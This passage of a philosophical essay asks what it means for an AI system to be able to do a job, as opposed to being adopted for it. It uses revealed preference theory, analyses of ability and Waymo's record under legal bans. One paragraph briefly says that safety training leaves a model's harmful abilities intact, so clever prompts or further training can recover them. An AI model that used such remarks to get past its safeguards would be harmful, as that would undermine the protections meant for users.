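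A sound definition can still be useless if nobody can test for the tendency it describes. If biologists could estimate fitness only by counting offspring, and then used the estimate to explain the same count, their evidence would be circular even though their definition was not. Someone might raise the same worry about ability. Aguilera Briones says that a threshold based on "feasibility not adoption" is hard to settle without deployment. A trial on old claims leaves out parts of the job, such as dealing with an angry customer, but an insurer could test these by letting the system handle one office's claims for six months under supervision. If the law forbids even that, the system could decide each claim alongside a person whose decision is binding. Testing an ability may take some deployment, but far less than the wide adoption that the ability is meant to explain.

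The two philosophers who proposed the propensity interpretation criticized it ten years later (Mills by then was writing as Susan Finsen). They asked why a measure of fitness should cover only one generation, a question Sober takes up. An animal with ten sickly young may end up with fewer grandchildren than an animal with four healthy ones. Statements about ability can be ambiguous in the same way. A system that handles claims well for a week may do badly over a year in which the policies change, so anyone who says it can do the job needs to say for how long.

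### Preference and choice

Economists have argued about a similar circularity in their traditional practice of explaining what people buy by what they prefer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained that economists had little independent reason for their assumptions about preferences. They assumed, for example, that the more of one good a person has given up, the more of another good it takes to make up for losing the next unit. He asked why anyone should believe this, except that it leads to plausible predictions about demand. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" even in theories whose proponents claimed to have abandoned it.

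In the revealed preference theory that grew out of Samuelson's work, choice comes first and a preference ordering only represents it formally, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. Samuelson himself may not have rejected preferences. In *Not a behaviorist*, Moscati (2019) disputes the common view that Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, and argues that from around the middle of 1938 he favoured an ordinal theory, in which utility ranks options without measuring how much better one is than another.

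If preferring tea to coffee means only that a person chooses tea when both are available, her preference can't explain why she chose tea. But revealed preference theory can still be tested, because under its weak axiom someone who picks tea when she could have had coffee will not pick coffee on another occasion when she could have had tea. Two choices are enough to violate the axiom. The adoption definition includes no such rule, so it can't be used to predict what insurers in one country will do from what insurers in another have done.

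The weak axiom also applies only to options that a person could have chosen. Someone who orders tea in a café that has no coffee doesn't reveal whether she prefers tea to coffee. Similarly, the law prevents the insurer in the second country from using the AI system. Even a strict revealed preference theorist would therefore draw no conclusion from the fact that the insurer doesn't use it, yet under the adoption definition the system is incapable.

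The economist Amartya Sen criticised the theory for treating choice and preference as the same thing. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) retells his story of a polite dinner guest. The guest is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, since he takes the medium apple over the small one and then the small one over the medium. At home he would take the largest. His motives are stable, but they include not wanting to look greedy by taking the largest apple in company.

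Dietrich and List argue that several explanations can fit the same choices, and that the way to decide between them is to collect other evidence, such as what the guest says about his reasons. Similarly, an insurer that keeps its human claims handlers after a successful trial of an AI system may have found faults that the trial missed, or it may fear headlines about a machine denying a widow's claim. The choice is the same either way, but only the faults would count against the system's ability.

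They also separate the claim that choices are the only evidence economists may use from the claim that preferences are nothing more than choices. The first does not imply the second. Archaeologists rely on broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, someone who distrusts the tests that AI companies run might accept only adoption as evidence of ability, but that strict standard would not make ability the same thing as adoption.

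Anyone who says that low adoption reveals a lack of ability is assuming that ability and adoption are different things. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports Sen's point that behaviour can reveal a preference only if there is an internal state for it to reveal, and that whether the behaviour really expresses that state is then an open question. The same question arises about whether low adoption really reflects a lack of ability.

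Some economists think Sen's objections misread revealed preference theory, which they say never denied that people have motives. Hédoin (2016) examines this reply in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. A defender of the adoption definition could similarly say that systems do differ internally, but that calling them "capable" merely summarises what the market has done with them. This use of the word is coherent, but it means that the systems' capability can't explain the market's behaviour, just as a summary of the tea drinker's choices can't explain those choices.

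The parallel with preference fails in two ways. First, revealed preference theory is attractive because nobody can observe a preference directly, but anyone with access to the claims system can test it by giving it 1,000 claims and marking the results. Second, the tea drinker makes the choices that reveal her preference, whereas it is insurers who decide whether to adopt the system. Adoption therefore reveals what insurers want, and is evidence about the system only if they know how good it is and are free to act on that knowledge.

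### When a definition changes

Patel defines AGI by what it can do, such as completely automating 95% of knowledge work jobs, rather than by adoption. But he also writes that the lack of trillions in revenue shows that "my previous definition of AGI was too narrow".

This can't be literally right, because low revenue can't refute a definition, though it can count against a belief about the world. Patel says people once thought general understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples) were enough for AGI. The claim that a system with these abilities could do most knowledge work is a hypothesis. If today's models have them and still can't do the work, the work must require something else. Patel can then keep his 95% standard and add to his list of the abilities needed to meet it.

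But it matters how he knows that the models can't do the work. Suppose revenue is his only evidence. The models have all three abilities on his list and earn too little, so he adds continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A later model has this too and still earns too little, so he adds a fifth ability. Throughout, he maintains that employers would spend trillions on a model with every ability on the list. No failure can refute this claim, because he responds to each one by adding another ability. If he may add anything he likes, the last item amounts to "whatever else would make employers buy it", and he is then defining capability by adoption.

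Patel expects to revise his list of what AI needs at least once more. He predicts that by 2030 the laboratories will have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he will then say AI also needs "X, Y, and Z". His earlier lists were too short, so it is reasonable for him to suspect that this one is too, but this means he already doubts whether such progress will be enough. These unnamed requirements can't explain today's low revenue until someone says what they are and how to test for them without looking at the laboratories' revenue.

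Patel's argument about continual learning is much stronger, because it can be tested without relying on anyone's revenue. In his essay he recalls a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a new training process for every small task like this isn't worthwhile, whereas a person can learn it from a colleague's comments. To test this, a laboratory could give a model and a new assistant the same few weeks of feedback on its slides, and then compare their mistakes.

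Patel also points out that AI companies pay for special training to teach their models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive because, as he accepts, teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. He thinks this saving matters less for skills specific to one company.

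Revising a view counts as learning when independent evidence of this kind supports the change, and such evidence could also show the revised view to be wrong. If AI took over most knowledge work without learning on the job, continual learning would prove unnecessary. If models learned as well as new assistants do, and employers ignored them for years despite knowing this and being able to use them legally and cheaply, low revenue would prove a poor guide to ability. Someone who then proposed another missing ability, with low revenue as the only evidence for it, would make the claim unfalsifiable.

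Aguilera Briones proposes stricter rules for definitions that serve as public standards. Whoever sets the definition should fix the threshold in advance, record any change, keep results under the old version interpretable, and apply a new version only to later results. These rules are part of a scheme that only Aguilera Briones has applied so far, and no one has independently tested whether other people would reach the same verdicts. Patel does record his change, since he says that the models have in many ways surpassed what he would once have called AGI. But he breaks the last rule by applying his longer list to the same models whose low revenue prompted it.

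For someone trying to understand AI, revising the definition of AGI seems fine. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, it would have been silly to exempt Pluto because it had been called a planet for 76 years. But the terms of a bet should stay fixed until it is settled. Suppose two people bet in 2020 on whether AGI would exist by 2026, and agreed that understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning would be enough. If a model had all three by the deadline, the person who bet against AGI would have to pay, even if both of them now thought the list was too short.

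Contracts and laws need the same protection, and it also matters who can change the threshold in them. A company that had promised to give up certain rights once its AI reached a threshold would have an obvious reason to add another required ability after its model passed. Aguilera Briones proposes recording who wrote a definition, who decides whether a system has met it and who gains from the decision, though a definition isn't necessarily wrong because its author has a stake in it.

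## Ability as what a system would do under stated conditions

Anyone who rejects the adoption definition needs another account of the ability an AI system has while nobody is using it. Philosophers have disagreed about unused abilities since antiquity. In *Metaphysics* (Book Theta, chapter 3), Aristotle attacks the Megarians, Greek philosophers who held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so that a man who isn't building can't build. He gives none of their arguments, and *The Megaric Possibility Paradox* notes that they may not have been an organised school.

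Aristotle replies that people acquire the art of building by learning it, and lose it through forgetfulness, accident or the passing of time. A builder who stops for lunch hasn't lost it in any of these ways. If he did lose the art at noon, he would have to acquire it again when he went back to work at one o'clock, and Aristotle asks how he could. Likewise, if people can see only while they are seeing, then "the same people will be blind many times in the day". Change would also be impossible, because a man who can't stand up while he is sitting would sit for ever.

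The adoption definition is less strict than the Megarian view, since it lets a system keep its ability when the office closes for the night. But Aristotle's point about change is a problem for it too. Under this definition, if insurers bought only systems that could already do the job, no new system would ever get a first customer.

By Aristotle's test, something can act if nothing impossible would follow from its acting. This works for deciding whether a seated man can stand, but it seems too weak a test of whether someone can do a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) repeats Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life. The throw was possible, since he made it, but he still lacks the ability to hit the bull. An employer wants to know what would happen if someone tried to do the work.

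### Success on trying

According to the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The builder at lunch passes this test, unlike someone who has never laid a brick. In the eighteenth century, David Hume similarly described liberty as a power to act or not act according to what we will.

The word "can" may refer to a specific or a general ability. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs. If she is miles from a court without a racquet, she has only the general ability, because she has the same training but lacks the opportunity. A claims system that the law keeps idle is in a similar position to the player without a racquet.

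Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities as long as the same laws of nature govern them. Two copies of an insurance claims system therefore have the same narrow abilities even if they run in different countries. But a copy that can search the insurer's records has a wide ability that a copy without access lacks.

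### Counterexamples and replies

Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to red sugar balls. If he chose to take one from a bowl, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his hand. But he can't bring himself to choose one. The conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies that he is able to take one.

Donald Davidson proposed replacing "tried" with a reference to the desires and beliefs that would make the action reasonable. This doesn't help, because Lehrer's aversion also stops him from having the desire. Mandelkern and colleagues suggested that a person can do something if some action is practically available to them and trying that action would result in their doing it. Choosing a red sugar ball isn't practically available to Lehrer, so this account correctly implies that he can't choose one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Mandelkern and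 colleagues don't explain what makes an action practically available, which is close to what a theory of ability should explain.

Another counterexample is a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried. Yet she presumably could have made it. A defender can reply that the analysis covers only specific abilities, and that the golfer had the general ability but lacked the specific one at that moment. Romy Jaster instead defines ability by a success rate, so that someone can do a thing if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. On this definition, a golfer who sinks 95 of 100 easy putts can sink easy putts, and the darts player can't hit the bull.

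Jaster's version suits jobs well, because nobody expects an accountant never to make a mistake. But someone has to decide what proportion of successes is high enough and which situations are relevant. A system that handles 97% of ordinary insurance claims correctly might mishandle most of the claims that follow a flood.

More counterexamples come from the study of dispositions, such as fragility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of interference, each of which could also affect a trial of an AI system:

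- Masking: a fragile glass wouldn't break if someone struck it through thick packing, but it is still fragile. A law or an office firewall can similarly stop a system from doing work that it does well.
- Mimicking: a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would come apart when struck if a man who hates styrofoam were close enough to hear the sound and tear it up. An AI system might likewise seem to handle claims well because a clerk quietly corrects its decisions before they go out.
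- Finking: a dead electrical wire would conduct electricity if touched, provided that a device makes it live just before anything touches it. A supplier might similarly start retraining its system whenever a customer asks for a trial. The system would then succeed if the customer set it to work, although it can't do the work now.

Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, defend the simple conditional against these cases. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without its packing. David Lewis thought we could describe it either way, depending on how much we include in the stated condition, which Choi disputes. The disagreement matters little to an insurer as long as everyone says whether they mean the glass with or without its packing.

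Others, known as the new dispositionalists, treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, so masking the disposition doesn't remove the ability. Randolph Clarke objects that if something outside my control would stop me from doing a thing, then in an ordinary sense I can't do it. The new dispositionalists can answer that I lack only the specific ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the approach still has some of the conditional analysis's problems.

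Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer explain such disagreements by arguing that "can" depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. Suppose someone has stolen Jane's bike. She can ride a bike given her balance and her legs, but not given the theft. Jane's abilities don't depend on who is talking about her, but different speakers are interested in different facts about her situation. Two people who disagree about whether an AI "can" do accounts may only be making different assumptions about its access to the ledgers.

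Besides listing the facts, we have to ask what would reliably happen under those conditions, since almost anything is logically consistent with them. On Lewis's account, someone can do a thing relative to certain facts if their doing it is compatible with those facts. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, takes this to mean logically compatible. He objects that he can't speak Finnish given that he has never learnt it, even though his speaking it wouldn't contradict that fact.

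### Capabilities of AI models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI, with large language models as their main example. Roughly, they hold that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They leave open whether a model is an agent.

To apply the definition, someone first has to decide what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation construct, which consists of a way to generate cases, called queries, and a success condition for each. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the testers already know. In a test of whether a model can add two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it gives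 their sum.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability the testers care about. If they give Kevin only Yuan vases, his verdicts are evidence of how well he judges Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Ecological validity is the part of construct validity that concerns how closely the test resembles real use. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, its test should include a high proportion of such reviews. Old household claims would be a poor test of a system that an insurer intends to use after hurricanes.

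A benchmark tests an ability with a fixed set of queries and a scoring rule. Harding and Sharadin argue that benchmarks can provide evidence of an ability but can't define it, because there is always some gap between the test and the work. Many abilities have no benchmark, and some, such as organising one particular person's calendar, are unlikely to get one.

Kevin's performance also depends on background conditions such as the lighting, how long he may look and whether he can pick the vases up. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin count almost everything outside its core mathematical function as a background condition. That function takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token that might come next. The background conditions include the software that divides text into tokens, the method of choosing the next token, the prompt and any filter on the output.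 Harding and Sharadin regard this boundary as largely a convention, and think it makes sense to treat anything that stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. An employer who buys a finished product might reasonably count its search tool and standing instructions as part of the system.

By their definition, a model has an ability if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A failure with a badly written prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, just as Kevin doesn't lose his eye for vases in a dark room. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar cases. A single failure might come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the model's answer.

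*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, based on average performance over a range of queries and prompts. For a model *M*, a query *q*, a prompt *p* and a performance measure *m*, the capability is present if

E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ,

where E is the average and τ is a baseline that performance must stay significantly above, even when someone slightly rewords the query or prompt. Suppose that a model handles 95% of claims correctly with one carefully written prompt and 20% with each of nine ordinary ones. If users are equally likely to choose any of the ten, its average is 27.5%. Harding and Sharadin's definition could count this model as able to handle claims. With a baseline of 50%, the capability isn't present on the averaging definition, though *The Master Key Hypothesis* would call it latent, since prompting can bring it out. An insurer with someone who knows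 the good prompt has a useful system, and an insurer whose staff write their own probably doesn't.

### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin add the condition about trying because a model can give right answers by coincidence. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 whatever they ask, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin also cite the real case of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples that researchers wrote to make those rules fail.

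On their account, a model is trying to do something if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing it. This requires no will or conscious effort. They propose a test with two parts. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If the question is "what is 23 + 34?", the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that always answers 57 fails the first part, and a model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 would probably fail the second.

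A model can try to do a task and still fail. One that always forgets to carry will answer 47 when someone asks for 28 plus 29, but it is trying to add, because its answers depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing. A tester could check a claims system in the same way. Moving the date of an accident to before the policy began should turn a payment into a refusal, while reordering the paragraphs of the claimant's letter should make no difference.

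Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by generating many queries and running them under several sets of background conditions. They would then discard the outputs that aren't attempts, using a test chosen in advance, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Suppose an insurer's system declines to decide 200 of 1,000 claims and gets 776 of the other 800 right. It succeeds on 97% of the claims it tries to decide, but on only 77.6% of all claims. Harding and Sharadin warn that a success rate on attempts is weaker evidence when the model tries on few queries, and they recommend also reporting how often it tries if that matters in practice. It would matter to the insurer, whose staff would have to decide the remaining 200 claims.

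The distinction helps explain what safety training does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often the model tries to produce harmful material and leaves the underlying ability intact, since clever prompts or a little further training can bring the material back. They compare an external content filter to thick bubble wrap around a vase, which stops people from breaking the vase without removing their general ability to break it. If the filter worked perfectly, the model would keep its general ability to produce harmful material but lack the "deployment-specific" ability to do so.

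Suppose, though, that safety training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try. Harding and Sharadin accept that we would then want to say the model had lost the ability, even though it might still succeed if it tried. This is Lehrer's problem with the red sugar balls, and they suggest that the amendment about practically available actions could solve it. They would measure how available an action is to a text-only model by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as performing it.

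Their test for whether a model is trying also has limits. It can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, and for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the wording may be relevant. They think researchers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal workings as well.

### Stating the conditions for a job

"This system can handle household insurance claims" is incomplete until someone states the conditions. An insurer might set them as follows.

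| Condition | What the insurer holds fixed |
|---|---|
| Tools | The claims software and email, but no telephone |
| Data access | The policy, the claimant's file and past decisions, from the first day |
| Instructions | The manual that new employees receive, and a manager's answers to occasional questions |
| Setup time | Two weeks to connect the system and correct its early mistakes |
| Legal permission | Granted for the purpose of the question, whatever the law currently is |

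Changing any of the first four could change how well the system decides claims. Legal permission usually affects only whether the insurer may use those decisions, so the insurer can suppose it has permission and ask what would happen. Supposing this doesn't make the system legal, but a regulator considering whether to lift a ban has to suppose it too.

Setup time may include retraining, and Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model, although they accept that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. Employers, by contrast, don't think of a new claims handler as a different person after two weeks of training. The insurer should therefore say whether its claim is about the system as delivered or after setup, and how much training the setup includes.

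Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions in which each does best, within what its users could actually provide. They think identical conditions can be unfair, because the same prompt may hinder one model more than another. By the same reasoning, a human claims handler may wear her reading glasses during a comparison, and a system that can't read handwriting may have typed copies if the insurer already makes them.

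A job at one firm can also require less than the general ability. If an auctioneer sends Kevin only vases that he has already seen and memorised, he can do that job without being able to detect forgeries in general. He would struggle if the auctioneer started sending him unfamiliar vases.

### Assuming too much help

The opposite mistake is to allow any conditions at all. Thomas Aquinas's commentary on *Metaphysics Book IX* rejects, in the same lesson, both the Megarian view and the view that all things are possible. If any amount of help is allowed, a spreadsheet can handle insurance claims as long as an experienced claims handler types in each decision. Every system can then do every job, so telling a regulator that a system "can" do a job is as useless as it was under the adoption definition.

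Harding and Sharadin recognise that their definition might seem to allow this, since it requires only that the model succeed under some set of background conditions. They answer that a model which repeats information from its prompt isn't trying to do the task. If a tester changes the facts of a claim but leaves the handler's decision in the prompt, the spreadsheet's output stays the same, which shows that it was only copying the decision.

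Other kinds of help are harder to exclude. Suppose a claims handler reads each file and writes a half-page summary, and the system decides the claim from that summary. If a tester changes a relevant fact in the summary, the decision changes, so the system does base its decision on the facts it is given. But it can decide claims only from summaries, and much of the skill in handling a claim may be noticing what belongs in the summary.

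Unlimited attempts are another kind of help. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which chooses every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts on average to produce any particular letter of 100 tokens. It would write a perfect letter given enough time and a person to pick out the right one. A real system that produces twenty drafts for an expert to choose from is far better than UNIFORM, but the expert's choice is still part of the work.

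Testers can measure the effect of help by varying it. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) scores models that handle both images and text on a task without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps that the task depends on, and with false answers to those steps. Suppose a claims system decides 60% of claims correctly from the original files, 97% from accurate summaries and 30% from summaries with errors in them. The insurer would learn that the system is good at the final decision, but depends heavily on whoever writes the summaries and seldom catches that person's mistakes. The system would save a claims handler almost no work if writing a summary took her as long as deciding the claim used to.

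## Law, permission and awareness as barriers outside ability

An insurer can judge a claims system's ability by supposing that the law permits its use, and the same method works for other barriers. We suppose that the barrier is gone and someone sets the system to work, with the system and its tools, data and instructions unchanged. If the system would then do the job to the required standard, the barrier was outside its ability and only kept that ability from being used; otherwise, the system lacked the ability.

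Several barriers may keep a system out of a job at once, so the test supposes that someone sets it to work. After a ban ends, an insurer might still leave the system idle for fear of lawsuits. This would show that there was a second barrier, not that the system was incompetent. The system must also stay unchanged, so retraining it after the ban ends would invalidate the test.

### Women lawyers and foreign-trained doctors

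In 1869 Myra Bradwell passed the Illinois bar examination, but the state's supreme court refused her a licence because she was a woman. Neighbouring Iowa admitted Arabella Mansfield to its bar the same year. The Illinois legislature opened the state's professions to women in 1872. Its vote removed a legal barrier without changing women's ability to practise law.

In 1913 the English Court of Appeal upheld a woman's exclusion from the solicitors' profession while acknowledging her ability. The Law Society had refused to let Gwyneth Bebb, who had earned first-class marks in law at Oxford, sit its examinations for solicitors. The court ruled against her partly because no woman had ever been a solicitor, but the presiding judge said she was probably far better than many of the candidates who would take the examination. Parliament opened the profession to women in 1919.

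These cases refute the claim that anyone able to do a job will be doing it. They are weaker evidence against the more modest premise that no barrier keeps able workers out everywhere for long, since Iowa was an exception from the start. But English women had no such exception within their own legal system and had to wait until 1919.

Foreign-trained doctors are a present-day example. A surgeon who moves to the United States after operating in Manila for fifteen years usually has to pass American examinations and repeat years of hospital training before she may practise independently. She is still able to remove an appendix, even if she drives a taxi in the meantime. However, these requirements also keep out doctors who would struggle with unfamiliar drugs or with the language. In 2023 Tennessee passed a law allowing some experienced foreign-trained doctors to work under supervision without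 repeating the training, which in effect lets hospitals there apply the removal test to one doctor at a time.

The reason for refusing a licence therefore matters. If a candidate failed a relevant examination, the refusal is evidence about her ability. The Law Society wouldn't let Bebb take the examination, so its refusal was not evidence about her ability.

### Liability, procurement and distrust

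Liability can block deployment whether or not an AI is able to do the job. Suppose an insurer avoids a claims system because nobody knows who would have to pay for its mistakes. If the supplier agrees to pay and the system then handles claims well, the uncertainty was a barrier outside the system's ability. But if the supplier refuses because the system wrongly rejects one claim in ten, the fear of lawsuits comes from the system's own errors, and making someone else pay wouldn't correct them.

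Sometimes the barrier is a lack of data. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of driverless car crashes, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones. Insurers might therefore keep charging human-driver premiums for a safer driverless car until the data exist.

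Similarly, some procurement rules restrict who can sell software, while others test the software itself. A city might buy only from companies with three years of audited accounts, which would exclude a new company however good its product was. The city could use that product if it waived the rule. It might also require proof that the software doesn't leak residents' records, but software that leaks would still do so if the city dropped this requirement.

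Customers' distrust is a barrier outside ability when it only keeps them away. A passenger may be too afraid to get into a driverless car that would have driven him perfectly well. In other jobs, distrust interferes with the work itself, since a therapist can't do much for a client who says nothing. Whether the barrier is outside ability then depends on what caused the distrust. Clients may hold back because an AI therapist keeps forgetting what they said, which is a fault in its work. But if they talked freely for a month and stopped only on learning that it was software, their silence doesn't show that it did the work badly. Similarly, if jurors in 1922 ignored a barrister because she was a woman, that didn't mean she had argued badly, although a client who wanted to win might still have hired a man.

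### The dispute over self-driving cars

Sceptics about self-driving cars argue much as Patel does about language models. They say companies would already have automated driving everywhere if their cars were as competent as people, because it could be one of the largest commercial opportunities in history. They also point out that operators restrict the cars to selected areas and employ people to help them remotely. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work until 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that the companies had moved the person out of sight rather than removed them. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander instead blames regulation for Waymo's delay.

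Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the most established operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) puts its service at more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 cities, up tenfold in less than two years from 50,000 a week in May 2024. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026. Waymo is still much smaller than Uber, which provides more than a million passenger trips an hour worldwide, according to figures in Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

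#### The safety record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and excluded freeways from those figures. Part of the reduction may come from empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger.

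An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large difference. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers. Driverless operators have to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers often leave unreported, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

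The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* lists crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 4% higher, but that figure comes from a small sample.

Jacobs also points out that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is suitable for judging whether the cars make the roads safer, but it is a low standard for a taxi driver, since no taxi company would knowingly put a drunk driver on the road. Waymo's cars also tended to use slower streets. Half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

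A taxi driver's work involves more than avoiding crashes. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* mentions cars that blocked emergency responders and passed stopped school buses. It also quotes Abdullahi Abshair, a rideshare driver who has helped elderly passengers with their groceries and taken drunk passengers home safely. The cars can't help with groceries, so if that help is part of the job, they do only some of it.

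#### Remote help

Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per helper, or fewer on the road if some were parked. So few helpers can't be doing most of the driving. But the ratio doesn't show how often a car would get stuck without them, and a car that got stuck once a day with nobody to help would be a poor substitute for a driver. The *remote assistance investigation report* from Senator Markey's office calls the helpers' role in safety "important and little-understood". The claim that a Waymo car can do the driving should include remote help among its conditions.

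#### Where the law forbids driverless taxis

New York law requires a licensed driver to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because the legislature didn't support it. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports opposition from drivers' unions and street safety groups, and a poll in which self-driving cars were deeply unpopular.

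Massachusetts doesn't allow self-driving cars either, according to Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026). Infobae reports that Chicago and Washington, D.C., had not legalised driverless cars by October 2026. A bill in Washington would delay commercial service until 2028 and limit each operator to 200 vehicles.

The Minneapolis City Council voted 7–6 on 1 October 2026 to require a licensed person in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Robin Wonsley, the council member behind the ordinance, said it was about public safety and protecting immigrant workers' jobs (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*). Mayor Jacob Frey called it a backdoor ban (FOX 9, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026) and vetoed it. Two weeks later the council failed to override him.

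If the cars drove better, the safety case for requiring a monitor would weaken, but the cars would also threaten more jobs, which is the other reason for the ordinance. A city that bans the cars to protect drivers' jobs may be doing so because it thinks the cars can do the work.

Even so, repealing New York's law might not be enough for today's cars to succeed there. Waymo had permission to test eight cars in parts of the city, each with a person behind the wheel, partly to collect data and refine its system. It would presumably have learned more from a large service. A law can therefore leave a system's present ability unchanged and still keep it from gaining more. The removal test applies to the cars as they are now, so their record in Phoenix can't establish how they would do in a Manhattan snowstorm.

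#### California's freeway ban

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Waymo's driverless trips on freeways. One car had driven into a construction zone, and a day later another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the department also cited similar incidents going back to May.

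California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips is a legal barrier, but it fails the removal test because it follows from a lack of ability that lifting the ban wouldn't fix. Waymo had voluntarily stopped its freeway trips in May because of concerns about construction sites, then resumed them at the end of July, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*. For the next three months the law allowed the trips, and cars still drove into places they should have avoided. After the ban, Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Austin and Miami, where California's order didn't apply. To return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars have improved near roadworks.

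#### Which side is right

The sceptics are right that law doesn't explain everything. Waymo has offered the public driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020, yet people still do most of the driving there. But a fleet of 3,000 cars couldn't replace those drivers however well it drove, and building more cars takes time and money. The large potential reward gives companies a strong reason to expand, but it doesn't mean they could have finished by now.

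Whether self-driving cars can do the job depends on which job is meant. With remote help, they can carry passengers along ordinary streets in several cities, and they crash less often than the average person. If a similar city forbids them, the law is a barrier outside their ability. But they haven't shown that they can drive everywhere a licensed person can, and their performance on freeways with roadworks shows that they can't.

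### Abilities that developers withhold

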